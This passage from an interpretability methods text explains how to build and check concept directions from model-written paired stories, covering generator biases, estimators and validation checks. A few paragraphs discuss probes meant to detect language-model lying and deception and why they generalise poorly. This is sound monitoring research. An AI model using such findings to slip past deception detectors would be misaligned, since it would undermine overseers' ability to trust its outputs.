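| Emotion stories | One language model, which is also the subject model | Topic, general form and approximate length | Characters, plot, point of view, typical gestures |
| Paired stories | Two larger language models | Setup, characters, order of events, genre, language and range of lengths | Moral tone, stock phrases, how extreme each pole is |
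| Persona vectors | The subject model, under instructions from another model | The questions | Length, tone and format of the answers, and anything else the instructions affect |
| One-word pairs | An agent or other language model | The whole sentence except one word | The word itself and its associations |
| One prompt with two endings | A person or a language model | Everything before the ending | Everything in the ending |

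Tighter control removes more confounds but restricts which concepts a researcher can study. A single pronoun can convey gender, whereas no single word can convey sycophancy, because whether "great idea" is sycophantic depends on the idea. Concepts like sycophancy need enough text to describe both a situation and someone's response to it, and each additional sentence can introduce more of the generator's habits. For such concepts, paired stories are the best compromise for studying how a model represents the concept in general, while persona vectors are more suitable for studying how one particular model behaves.

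### Intellectual honesty and overclaiming, from definition to text

One of the 1,036 pairs of Scherbakov and colleagues is intellectual honesty about limits versus overclaiming. These labels leave a lot open. An overclaimer might be a liar, an optimist or someone who has misread the evidence, and a generator could easily portray the honest person as timid. A researcher might narrow the contrast down like this:

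> One person claims only as much as their evidence supports, while another claims more. Confidence, modesty and whether the claim turns out to be true are irrelevant to this contrast.

A reader can notice such a gap only if the text says what the evidence is. The subject model sees the stories and not the setup, so both stories have to include this information. A prompt for paired stories could then read:

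> Write a setup of two or three sentences, then two stories based on it. In the setup, say what the main character has checked, what they have not checked, and who wants to know. Mention these facts early in both stories. In story A, the character claims only what the checks support. In story B, the character claims more than that. Use the same people, order of events and final scene in both stories. The character speaks plainly and firmly in both. End each story before anyone finds out whether the claim was true, and do not comment on the claim. Each story should be 300 to 380 words long. Do not use "honest", "humble", "exaggerate", "overclaim" or close synonyms.

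The instruction to speak firmly is needed because a generator would otherwise probably make the honest character hesitate, and the direction would pick up hesitation. The stories end early so that the overclaimer doesn't get caught and regret it, since that would add guilt and punishment to that end of the direction. The ban on comments prevents a similar unwanted difference, because a closing remark about the value of candour would probably appear in only one of the stories.

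Suppose the generator's setup is about Petra, a bridge inspector who has checked four of a bridge's six supports and found them sound. The town council wants to know whether the bridge can open. A shortened version of story A might be:

> Petra reached four of the bridge's six supports before dark. She hung her wet coat on the radiator and sat down by the door. The chairman asked if the bridge could open on Monday. "The four near the banks are sound," she said. "I haven't seen the two in the deep channel." He wrote it down and thanked her for coming. Her coat was still wet when she put it back on.

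And story B:

> Petra had reached four of the bridge's six supports before dark. She hung her wet coat on the radiator and sat down by the door. The chairman asked if the bridge could open on Monday. "The four near the banks are sound," she said. "The two in the deep channel are sound too." He wrote it down and thanked her for coming. Her coat was still wet when she put it back on.

Only one sentence differs, and it has nine words in both versions. Petra doesn't lie about which supports she reached, so the contrast is not simply honesty versus deception. A researcher who averages from the 50th token starts at about the point where the stories diverge. A generator will rarely match two full-length stories this closely, but the example shows the goal of the prompt.

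The poles still differ in more than the concept. Petra's overclaim is good news for the council, while her honest answer is a disappointment. If all the setups worked this way, the direction would partly represent good news, so in half of them the overclaim should be bad news. For instance, Petra could find cracks in four supports and announce that the other two have cracks as well. The honest sentence also contains a negation and the word "I", which the overclaim lacks. Some setups should reverse this, with "The other two are still unchecked" as the honest sentence and "I don't see any problem with the other two" as the overclaim. It's safer to specify these variations in the prompt than to hope that the generator will produce them in equal numbers.

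The setups should also match the intended use. A researcher who wants to know when an AI system overstates its own abilities needs some stories about abilities, such as one in which a client asks a translator whether she can handle a legal contract. If the stories only cover findings about bridges, the resulting direction might miss such cases.

The persona-vector recipe would approach the same concept through two system prompts. One could tell the subject model to say which parts of its answer it is unsure of, and the other could tell it to present everything as established fact. The questions have to go beyond what the model knows, for example by asking for the population of a small village in 1850. If the question is about the capital of France, the model knows the answer and has nothing to overclaim, so both prompts should lead to much the same reply. Even with such hard questions, the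 honest answers will probably contain many more phrases like "I'm not certain", and the researcher can't use a shared plot or fixed tone to prevent this.

Pairs of sentences that differ in one word are poorly suited to finding a direction for overclaiming. "The trial proves that the drug works" is a stronger claim than "The trial suggests that the drug works", but it is an overclaim only if the trial was weak. A direction found from such pairs would mostly separate strong verbs from cautious ones.

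Finally, the researcher must decide how to present the finished stories to the subject model. Scherbakov and colleagues compared five formats, including plain text, a message from a user and a reply by the model itself. Averaged over all their concepts, the cosine similarity between vectors from different formats ranged from about 0.92 to 0.97 in Qwen3-8B, so the choice usually matters little. Vectors for contrasts such as comforting versus tormenting barely changed. But calibrated certainty versus false precision, which is similar to intellectual honesty versus overclaiming, was among the contrasts most sensitive to format in all three model families. For a direction of this kind, it makes sense to record activations in the format the researcher plans to use, and to compute the vector in at least one other format for comparison.

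## How the generator's habits and errors enter the direction

Even a detailed prompt leaves many choices to the generator, such as where a story takes place and whether it ends with a lesson. Generators tend to make these choices the same way each time. Such a habit becomes part of the direction unless it is equally common at both poles. A short calculation shows how large a part.

### The size of the bias

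Suppose every property of a text adds a fixed vector to its activations. Expressing the concept adds c, and each habit j, such as a funeral scene or a closing moral, adds its own vector bⱼ. Habit j appears in a fraction pⱼ of the positive texts and a fraction qⱼ of the negative ones. The two averages are then:

positive average = base + c + Σ pⱼbⱼ

negative average = base + Σ qⱼbⱼ

Here "base" stands for whatever all the texts share, and Σ means a sum over all the habits. Subtracting gives the difference in means:

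v = c + Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)bⱼ

Each of the generator's habits enters the direction in proportion to the difference between its frequency in the positive texts and its frequency in the negative ones. If 90% of the texts in both sets end with a moral, the habit cancels out, but if 10% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones do, it enters the direction. Adding more texts from the same generator makes the estimates of the two frequencies more accurate but doesn't reduce the difference between them.

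For example, suppose the concept's effect is (1, 0) and a habit's effect is (0, 2), and the habit appears in 70% of the positive texts and 40% of the negative ones. The direction is (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (1, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the concept. If the researcher scales this direction to length 1 and uses it as a probe, it still wrongly scores a text with only the habit higher (1.03) than a text with only the concept (0.86).

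On new texts from the same generator, this probe would have an AUROC of 0.88. On texts from a source with the opposite habit, present in 40% of positive texts and 70% of negative ones, its AUROC would be 0.58, not much better than guessing.

In real activations, the effects of different properties don't simply add up. A smile probably changes the activations differently in a story about cruelty than in one about joy. Researchers can still use the formula to decide what to look for, namely properties that are more frequent in the texts for one pole than in those for the other.

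### Phrases, register and length

Language models have writing habits distinctive enough to identify them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between models is in word choice, since accuracy was still 88.9% after they shuffled the words of each response. For instance, ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often wrote "according to". The content differs too. When another model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese, a classifier could still identify the original model more than 91% of the time.

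Most of the generator's habits cancel out if the same generator writes the texts for both poles. If a researcher instead compared generated stories about grief with neutral passages from an encyclopedia, the generator's habits would all be much more common in the stories, and the direction might separate generated text from human text just as well as it separates text about grief from text without it.

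Even a single generator can write differently depending on the concept. It might give honest characters short, plain sentences and deceivers long, elaborate ones, and the direction would then partly represent elaborate language.

Differences in length can also enter the direction. When a researcher averages activations over a story's tokens, a longer story's average includes more of the later events. If the deceptive stories run longer because the generator adds a scene in which the liar gets caught, the direction also reflects that scene. Asking for equal lengths helps with this problem but leaves most of the generator's other habits in place. When Sun and colleagues limited every response to one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier still identified which of four models had written a response with 93.0% accuracy.

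### Scenarios tied to one pole

A fingerprint shows that a generator has habits, but not that those habits differ between the poles. The clearest evidence of such differences comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a dataset for this task, writers start from a sentence such as "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" and add three more: one that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it.

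Crowdworkers wrote the early datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, and their wording often revealed the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a classifier could do well without seeing the first sentence. For example, when people had to write a second sentence that might be true given the first, they often added a purpose, such as selling bamboo "to help provide for her family".

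The label is easier to guess from sentences written by language models than from sentences written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that crowdworkers had received. A classifier that saw only the added sentence reached 86–96% accuracy on the models' datasets, compared with 72% on the human one. To contradict the sentence about the hikers, GPT-4 wrote that two women are swimming in a pool, and it used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times across its dataset. Judging by the paper's word counts, "swimming" appeared in roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions and under 2% of its other sentences, about the same gap as in the worked example. A direction for contradiction computed from these sentences would therefore include swimming, which has nothing to do with contradiction.

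Some giveaways seem to come from the prompt. Llama used the word "Someone" about 4,000 times, almost always in sentences that might be true, and the prompt's example of such a sentence also contained that word. An example that illustrates only one pole can therefore lead the generator to repeat the example's wording in text for that pole.

The generators also shared many of their giveaways. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did well on the other models' sentences. A classifier trained on the human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than it scored on new human ones. Using several generators would not make these shared giveaways less common.

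Stories show similar repetition. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models simply to write a story, 5,000 times each. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in published novels.

Suppose the generator put half of its lonely characters in lighthouses but only a tenth of its joyful ones. Because of that 40-percentage-point gap, the direction for loneliness would also partly represent the sea. If lighthouses were equally common in both sets of texts, their effect would cancel out.

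Banning the most common names or settings would help only with those details. The methods in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) removed up to 95% of the excess repetition of names across 20 models, but the plots still converged when the prompt gave no specific premise. *Echoes in AI* (2025) likewise reports that models reuse the same combinations of plot elements, even across different models, and that these combinations rarely appear in stories people wrote from the same prompts.

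Language models describe some concepts mostly with one image. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. If a researcher found a direction for time by contrasting these metaphors with metaphors about love, it would probably have a large component for rivers.

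### Narrow and stereotyped versions of the concept

If a habit appears in every positive text and no negative one, its gap is 1. In the worked example, the direction would become (1, 2), and its cosine similarity with the concept would be only 0.45. Nothing in the dataset would reveal the problem, because every text would contain either both the concept and the habit or neither.

A direction can miss part of a concept when all the texts use one narrow version of it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception, and notes that probes presented as deception detectors were often trained on data that only taught them to detect lies. People can also deceive with true statements, for example by mentioning a car's new tyres and leaving out its faulty brakes, and a direction for false statements could miss this kind of deception. One of the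 eight probes came from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no". In that dataset, every difference between those two words separates the two classes perfectly.

Narrow training data can also produce misleading findings about the models themselves. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. With standard training data, the probes handled new writing styles poorly, and detection seemed to get worse in larger models. After Kumar added texts in varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC on unseen styles was 0.979–0.983 in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model, which showed that the apparent effect of size had come from the training texts.

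Stereotypes also narrow a concept. Proebsting and Poliak found that words for men tended to appear with mentions of violence, work and physical activity, both in the inference datasets written by models and in the one written by people. If a generator makes most of its aggressive characters men and most of its gentle ones women, the direction for aggression will include gender, much as Ekin and Gandelsman's direction for age did.

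A test set from the same generator usually contains the same version of the concept as the training set, so a direction can score well on it and still reflect the generator's habits and errors. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own datasets, in which one model wrote every example from the same prompt.

### Refusals, softened text and wrong labels

Many chat models refuse some requests for cruel or violent text. Any refusals that a researcher doesn't remove go into the average with the stories. Even a few can matter, because a refusal differs from a story in almost every respect. Suppose 10% of the texts on the cruel pole are refusals, and the effect of being a refusal is five times as large as the concept's. Only 90% of the concept remains, and refusal contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the direction is (0.9, 0.5). Its cosine with the concept is 0.87, so the refusals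 distort the direction almost as much as the habit with a gap of 30 points.

The generator may also accept a request but soften the text, for example by writing a character who is merely rude, and this is harder to notice than a refusal. Hamilton and Mimno found indirect evidence of softening in OLMo 3, a model with public training data. After its initial training, OLMo 3 learned from about 79,000 stories, many of which contained crude humour or adult content, but it rarely writes such stories. It favours the lighthouse type, although only 3.8% of those training stories contained any of the 11 words that mark it, such as "lighthouse" and "Elias". Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training leads models to prefer the safest stories, but they have not tested this.

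Softening turns the direction only in combination with the generator's habits, because it weakens the concept's effect and leaves the effect of the habits unchanged. If the cruel stories express cruelty only half as strongly, the direction in the worked example changes from (1, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.6), and its cosine with the concept drops from 0.86 to 0.64.

Random labeling errors have the same effect. If a fraction e of the positive texts lacks the concept and a fraction f of the negative texts expresses it, c shrinks to (1 − e − f)c. With an error rate of 15% in each set, the worked example gives (0.7, 0.6) and a cosine of 0.76.

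Labelling errors are often more common under some labels than others. When Proebsting and Poliak checked samples of the inference data, they agreed with 99–100% of GPT-4's labels for possible and contradictory sentences, but with only 84% for sentences that were supposed to follow from the first one. For Llama, the figures were 98% and 73%. A model might, for example, write a sentence that is supposed to follow from the first one but add a detail that the first one doesn't support. Such errors would partly cancel the difference the researcher wants to find. Overall agreement, which was 94.3% for GPT-4, doesn't show how accuracy varies between labels, so a researcher should check it separately for each pole.

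### Low diversity

Researchers still disagree about how repetitive language models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models, which suggests that models converge on the same ideas. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Among pairs with different ideas, 20–32% exceeded 0.8, the similarity threshold used in the original work. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither project measured how similar human answers would be.

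*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) directly compares stories by language models with stories by people. Annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third. Stories by language models were consistently more alike than stories by people, especially when the same model had written them.

Low diversity makes a dataset smaller than it looks. If a generator writes 1,000 stories per pole from ten plots, each pole has only ten independent choices of plot. Suppose three of the positive plots take place in a hospital and none of the negative ones do. This could easily be chance, but writing more stories from the same plots won't remove the 30-percentage-point gap in hospital settings.

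Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, may not help much. Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of five temperatures Llama 3.1 8B had used. It was right only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the outputs were fairly similar across temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues did make answers more diverse by changing the prompt.

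### Separating noise from bias

In a small dataset, accidental differences between the texts also enter the direction. A researcher can estimate their size by computing the direction twice, each time from N new texts per pole. If the texts are independent, the cosine between the two results should be roughly:

cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + k/N)

k is the total variance of the texts, summed over both poles and divided by the squared distance between the poles' true averages.

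This formula fits the results of Scherbakov and colleagues. They found a cosine of 0.39–0.47 between vectors from 8 stories per pole, which implies a k of about 9 to 12.5. The formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91–0.93 for 128 stories, exactly the range they found. With that many stories, the median AUROC was 0.985–0.997.

Splitting the full set of 1,000 stories per pole into two halves gave a cosine of 0.994–0.995, higher than the 0.98 that the formula predicts for 500 stories. This is probably because the split kept the two stories from each setup together, so incidental details of the setup appeared on both poles and cancelled out. The result implies a k of about 3, which would make a matched pair of stories worth three or four unmatched pairs.

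None of these figures measures bias, because both halves contain the same habits with the same gaps. With unlimited texts, two directions from the worked example would have a cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.86 with the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from their two generators, again with 500 stories per pole. The median cosine was only about 0.87, so much of that disagreement must come from differences between the generators' texts.

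Fast convergence can be a warning sign. The less vocabulary the two poles shared, the more quickly the vectors stabilised, with a correlation of about 0.6 in each model. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilise. Differences in vocabulary separate the poles and make k smaller, whether they come from the concept or from the generator's habits. A researcher whose direction stabilises after a handful of texts should check whether a few words account for the result.

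### How other estimators respond to a habit

A researcher can also compute the direction with logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier to the two poles, or with principal component analysis of the differences between paired texts. To compare the methods, we can let the concept's strength in the worked example vary from text to text. It averages 1 on the positive pole and 0 on the negative pole, with a standard deviation of s around each average. The habit appears independently of this strength. The table gives each direction's cosine with the concept.

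| Method | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| First principal component of the differences, without centring | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| First principal component of the differences, with centring | 0 | 1.00 |

The difference in means depends only on the averages, not the spread. Logistic regression weights each coordinate by how well it predicts the label. Here the weight is 1/s² for the concept and ½ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.63 for the habit, because the odds that a text is positive are 3.5 times as high with the habit as without it. The classifier relies mostly on the concept when it separates the poles clearly, but if the concept is hard to detect, the habit predicts the label better and dominates the direction.

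A classifier can also miss the concept when the habit is equally common on both poles, a problem that *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes for truth directions. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0) and the habit's effect is (1, 1), much larger than any other variation. The difference in means is (1, 0), but logistic regression finds something close to (1, −1), because a score along that direction doesn't change when the habit appears. This makes it a better detector on those texts, but its cosine with the concept is only 0.71, and steering with it would also reduce the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between the direction in which a feature moves the activations and the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which coincide only under special conditions.

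Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They added known features, such as a timestamp, to images so they could compare each estimated direction with the change the feature actually caused. The classifier's direction separated the images better, but the difference in means was closer to the true direction at every layer they tested. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods for steering a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on six concepts. The difference in means had the higher success rate on four, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), where it succeeded 28% of the time against the classifier's 6%. The classifier did slightly better on one concept, and the two methods tied on the other.

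Principal component analysis usually starts with centring, which subtracts the average difference. This removes the difference in means and leaves only the variation between pairs. In the example, the habit contributes a variance of 1.8 and the concept contributes 2s², so the method returns only the habit when s is 0.5. It finds the concept when s is 2, but only because the concept's strength then varies more than anything else.

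The problem is worst when one pole is a single fixed text. A researcher might subtract the activations for many ordinary words, one at a time, from those for "Tell me about oceans". The part that represents oceans is the same in every difference, so centring removes it and leaves the variation among the ordinary words. In *Two bugs in repeng*, a post about a software library for steering, bamdad found that the resulting direction matched the first principal component of the ordinary words alone, with an absolute cosine of 1.000 at every layer. Directions from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1–0.4, compared with 0.98 for the difference in means.

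Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the difference in means is the best single vector for moving the negative texts' activations onto those of their positive partners, measured by average squared error. It also gave the highest accuracy for all seven behaviours on which they steered a Llama chat model. For corrigibility, it reached 90%, compared with 82% for a classifier and 68% for the first principal component of the differences. However, the proof concerns only the texts in the dataset, so if the positive texts mention lighthouses more often than the negative ones, the best vector also represents lighthouses.

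The difference in means is therefore the best default for steering or for studying how a model represents a concept, partly because its bias is easy to calculate. A classifier may be better if the goal is only to detect the concept in similar texts. But changing the estimator can't repair a badly confounded dataset. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from natural language inference, where the positive examples are problems that a model solves and the negative examples are problems it gets wrong. If most of the errors are on contradictions, the difference in means mainly represents the answer "entailment" (that the second sentence follows from the first) rather than correct reasoning. A vector from principal component analysis failed in the same way, and steering with it lowered the model's accuracy on entailment problems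 to 44.2%.

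## Checking the generated texts before using them

A better estimator can't fix a badly confounded dataset, so researchers look for problems in the texts before they compute a direction. The checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to most laborious.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | Duplicates, fragments, refusals, banned words | Anything that depends on meaning |
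| Reading a sample | Common faults and conspicuous habits | Rare faults and modest gaps between the poles |
| Relabelling with the labels hidden | Texts that don't express the intended pole | Confounds in correctly labelled texts |
| Shuffled labels | Memorisation and errors in the procedure | All confounds |
| Classifiers that see only the text | Differences in length, punctuation and vocabulary | Differences in plot or tone that leave no trace in the words |
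| Automated pattern search | Differences that a line of code can test for | Differences that code can't express |

### Screening and reading a sample

A short program can find the most obvious faults. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) sorts generated texts into valid ones, exact copies of the text that the generator should have changed, truncated conversational filler, and fragments of three words or fewer. For stories, a program can also count refusals, banned words and texts outside the requested length range. It should count these separately for each pole, because a fault that is equally common on both mostly cancels out.

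Next, someone has to read the texts. For their emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions. If a fault affects a fraction p of one emotion's stories, the chance that n random stories all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher who reads ten stories has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of that emotion's stories (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the researcher would have to read 59. Reading ten gives a 95% chance only if the fault affects about a quarter of the stories or more.

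The 300 stories together are a much better test of faults that affect every emotion, because a fault in 1% of all stories would be absent from the sample only 5% of the time. But the sample includes no stories for 141 of the 171 emotions. If the researchers pick the thirty emotions at random, they have only about a 7% chance of finding a fault that appears in 5% of the stories for a single emotion.

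Hollowell read a sample of the same size from the replication's new stories and describes the two that failed. In one, the situation implied exasperation but the story never showed it. In the other, a character who should have been perplexed felt guilty instead. Hollowell also removed generator artifacts from roughly 185 stories, or 0.09% of the full set. A random sample of 300 would have contained none of those stories about three times out of four, so screening should cover every text.

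Reading is less reliable for habits, because the reader has to notice how often something happens on each pole. In the earlier worked example, the habit appears in 70% of the texts on one pole and 40% on the other. With ten texts per pole, the measured difference has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 texts per pole, the standard error falls to about 7 points. A first reading is therefore best used to list suspected habits, such as guilt or closing morals, which can then be counted in a larger sample.

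### Relabelling with the labels hidden

A reader who knows that a story is meant to be about perplexity may accept it even if it is really about guilt. Showing the judge only the text and the definition of the concept keeps the intended label from influencing the judgment. Researchers usually use a language model as the judge because it can check the whole dataset.

*CG-Probes* (2026), a project on classifying patients' messages, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite real messages to fit a target grade. GPT-5.4 mini then graded each rewrite without access to the target. The researchers kept only the rewrites whose grade matched the target, 94% on one grading scale and 90% on another.

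Using a judge from a different model family than the generator helps catch wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the generated texts are mislabelled, and the judge is right on 92% of texts, whether or not they are mislabelled. If the researcher drops every text on which the judge disagrees with the label, only about 1% of the remaining labels are wrong. But if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the generator and accepts half of the mislabelled texts, about 6% are wrong. The judge agrees with the labels at a similar rate in both cases (84% and 88%), so detecting shared mistakes requires labels from people or from a judge that makes different mistakes.

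Filtering by relabelling can also leave a more stereotyped version of the concept, because a judge is most likely to reject subtle examples. Nor can relabelling remove confounds. If every cruel character in a dataset is a man, a perfect judge will confirm every label, and cruelty will still be confounded with being male.

### From book sentences to a probe

Abdelwahab and colleagues combined several of these safeguards in datasets for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their procedure shows what the safeguards achieve and which problems remain.

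Each pair of texts follows the structure of a template, which is one to three consecutive sentences from an old book. The 30,000 templates came from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, after GPT-4o removed passages that were incoherent or not mainly about people. The instructions required the negative text in each pair to avoid both the concept and its opposite. To vary the content, the researchers changed the setting every five examples, using workplaces, sports, politics, music and others.

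GPT-4o then relabelled every text from the definition alone. The researchers kept a pair only if its two texts received opposite labels. They also dropped any pair in which either text used the concept's name or a close synonym. For ambition, they searched for words built on "ambit" and "aspir". The final datasets contained between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

To check the relabelling, four people labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers removed texts on which people were divided or unsure, GPT-4o matched the human labels on 98% of the ambition texts and 93% of the envy texts. Accuracy on the full datasets may be lower because these figures cover only the clear cases. For the other two concepts, one person supplied the labels, and GPT-4o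 matched 92% of them.

Some of the published examples still have problems. In one pair for democracy, the positive text says that residents "have every right to be heard", while the negative text says they "have every right to express concern". Both arguably fit the definition, which includes equal rights and leaders who answer to the people. The templates also match the grammar of the two texts but not always their subject matter. Among the five ambition pairs in the paper's appendix, two positive texts mention startups and two negative texts involve photo albums. Five pairs are too few to establish a pattern, so a reader should count startups and albums in a larger sample.

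The researchers trained probes on seven models. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the final token at layer 15 reached 90–96% accuracy, depending on the concept. As a control, they shuffled the training labels or replaced the input with random tokens, and accuracy fell to about 50% in every model. They concluded that the probes relied on a meaningful relationship between activations and labels.

Another result in the same work is a reason for more caution. Before its first layer, a model represents each token by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so the average of these vectors depends only on how often each token appears. A probe on this average identified ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91% for the probe at layer 15. Token frequencies were therefore enough to achieve most of the later probe's accuracy.

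Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the model must still do more than this, because averages didn't work in 32-sentence stories where only two sentences showed the concept. Probe scores rose and fell with the concept when computed on the latest token, but not on the running average. But a long average dilutes two relevant sentences whether the evidence is in their words or their meaning, so word counts from only the last few words would have been a fairer comparison.

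### What shuffled labels test

A linear classifier with 4,096 numbers per text can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 texts perfectly, even a random one. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the concept. If a researcher shuffles the labels and the score stays high, the classifier is memorising the texts or the test is faulty.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, traces this idea to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. According to the review, high selectivity shows that the representation encodes the property. However, this holds only if nothing besides the property differs between the labels.

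In the worked example, shuffling the labels makes each group a random mixture of the two poles, so the habit appears in about 55% of the texts in each group, and the concept is evenly mixed too. Neither then predicts the label, so accuracy falls to chance whichever one the probe was using. A classifier that only counted lighthouses would pass this control as long as lighthouses were more common in texts from one pole.

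Researchers sometimes read too much into the result of a shuffled-label control. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71–0.77 for probes that predict whether a medical answer is correct, and an average of 0.488 with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the probes detect correctness and not "spurious structure". The control rules out structure unrelated to the labels, but correct answers might also be shorter or more cautious, and a probe that used those differences would also score about 0.5 with shuffled labels. Even with shuffled labels, the best layer reached 0.62 in one case, so picking the best of many layers can produce a score well above 0.5 by chance.

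An experiment on ten emotions in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows that passing a shuffled-label control doesn't rule out surface differences between the texts as the explanation for much of a probe's accuracy. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 10% for guessing. But a classifier that saw only word frequencies was right 54.6% of the time, achieving 83% of the best probe's improvement over guessing. This is why *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, calls for both a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences.

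### Classifiers that see only the text

To build a text-only classifier, a researcher turns each text into simple counts, such as how often each word appears, and trains a classifier to predict the text's pole from them. Researchers usually weight the word counts with TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries four inputs and uses the best as the baseline: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds counts of digits, commas and capitalised words, and credits a probe only with the accuracy it adds to the strongest baseline.

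In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier with only six features, which describe an answer's length, variety of vocabulary, average word length, hedging and use of negation. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.715. In HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones, it reached 0.973, largely because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In a medical dataset with hallucinations written by a language model, the six features reached 0.821 and word count alone reached 0.710, so matching the answers' lengths would have left other differences in place.

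The test texts should come from setups that the classifier hasn't seen. Namjoo and colleagues put both answers to a question in the same set, either training or test. For paired stories, a researcher should do the same with all the stories from one setup.

A classifier AUROC near 0.5 doesn't guarantee an unbiased direction. If a habit appears in a fraction p of the positive texts and q of the negative ones, that habit alone gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (p − q)/2. Refusals in 10% of the texts on one pole therefore give an AUROC of only 0.55. But in the earlier example, where a refusal moved the activations five times as far as the concept did, these refusals reduced the direction's cosine with the concept to 0.87. The bias depends on both how often a habit occurs and how strongly it affects the subject model, but the AUROC reflects only how often it occurs. Researchers should therefore report the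 features with the largest gaps between the poles along with the classifier's score.

Word statistics can also help explain how a vector behaves. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors stabilise faster when the two poles share less vocabulary. The similarity between the poles' word frequencies predicted stability about as well as five text statistics combined. Together, the five statistics distinguished the 52 least stable pairs from the 52 most stable with an AUROC of at least 0.966 in every model, and they predicted stability better than the subject model's own token vectors did. Story length correlated only weakly with stability (0.13–0.19), and how often stories named their own pole was unrelated to it.

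This doesn't make the stable vectors wrong. All five pairs about uniformity versus diversity were in the most stable third, and stories about uniformity would be expected to use different words from stories about diversity. All six pairs about honour and shame were in the least stable third, perhaps because the two come up in the same conversations.

### When words are legitimate evidence

One objection to text-only baselines is that they penalize datasets for differences in wording that legitimately reflect the concept. A story about envy would normally use some different words from a story about contentment. If a researcher discarded every dataset whose texts a classifier could sort by word counts, few would remain, and those would mostly contain unusual examples of their concepts.

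The objection is sound, and negation in TruthfulQA is a good example. Negation was the most useful of the six features, but the questions are about common misconceptions, so a true answer often has to deny something. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, though they still think so much information shouldn't be available without the question. Subtracting a text-only baseline from a probe's score can also underrate the probe, because the subject model may represent the concept properly and still give the same results as the word counter on most texts.

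Words alone are enough to identify some concepts but not others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment, while a probe reached 0.97. Words like "bad" are legitimate evidence of a negative opinion, but a classifier that only counts words and pairs of adjacent words handles sarcasm and longer negations poorly. The gap shows that the probe uses something besides word counts, though it may use them too.

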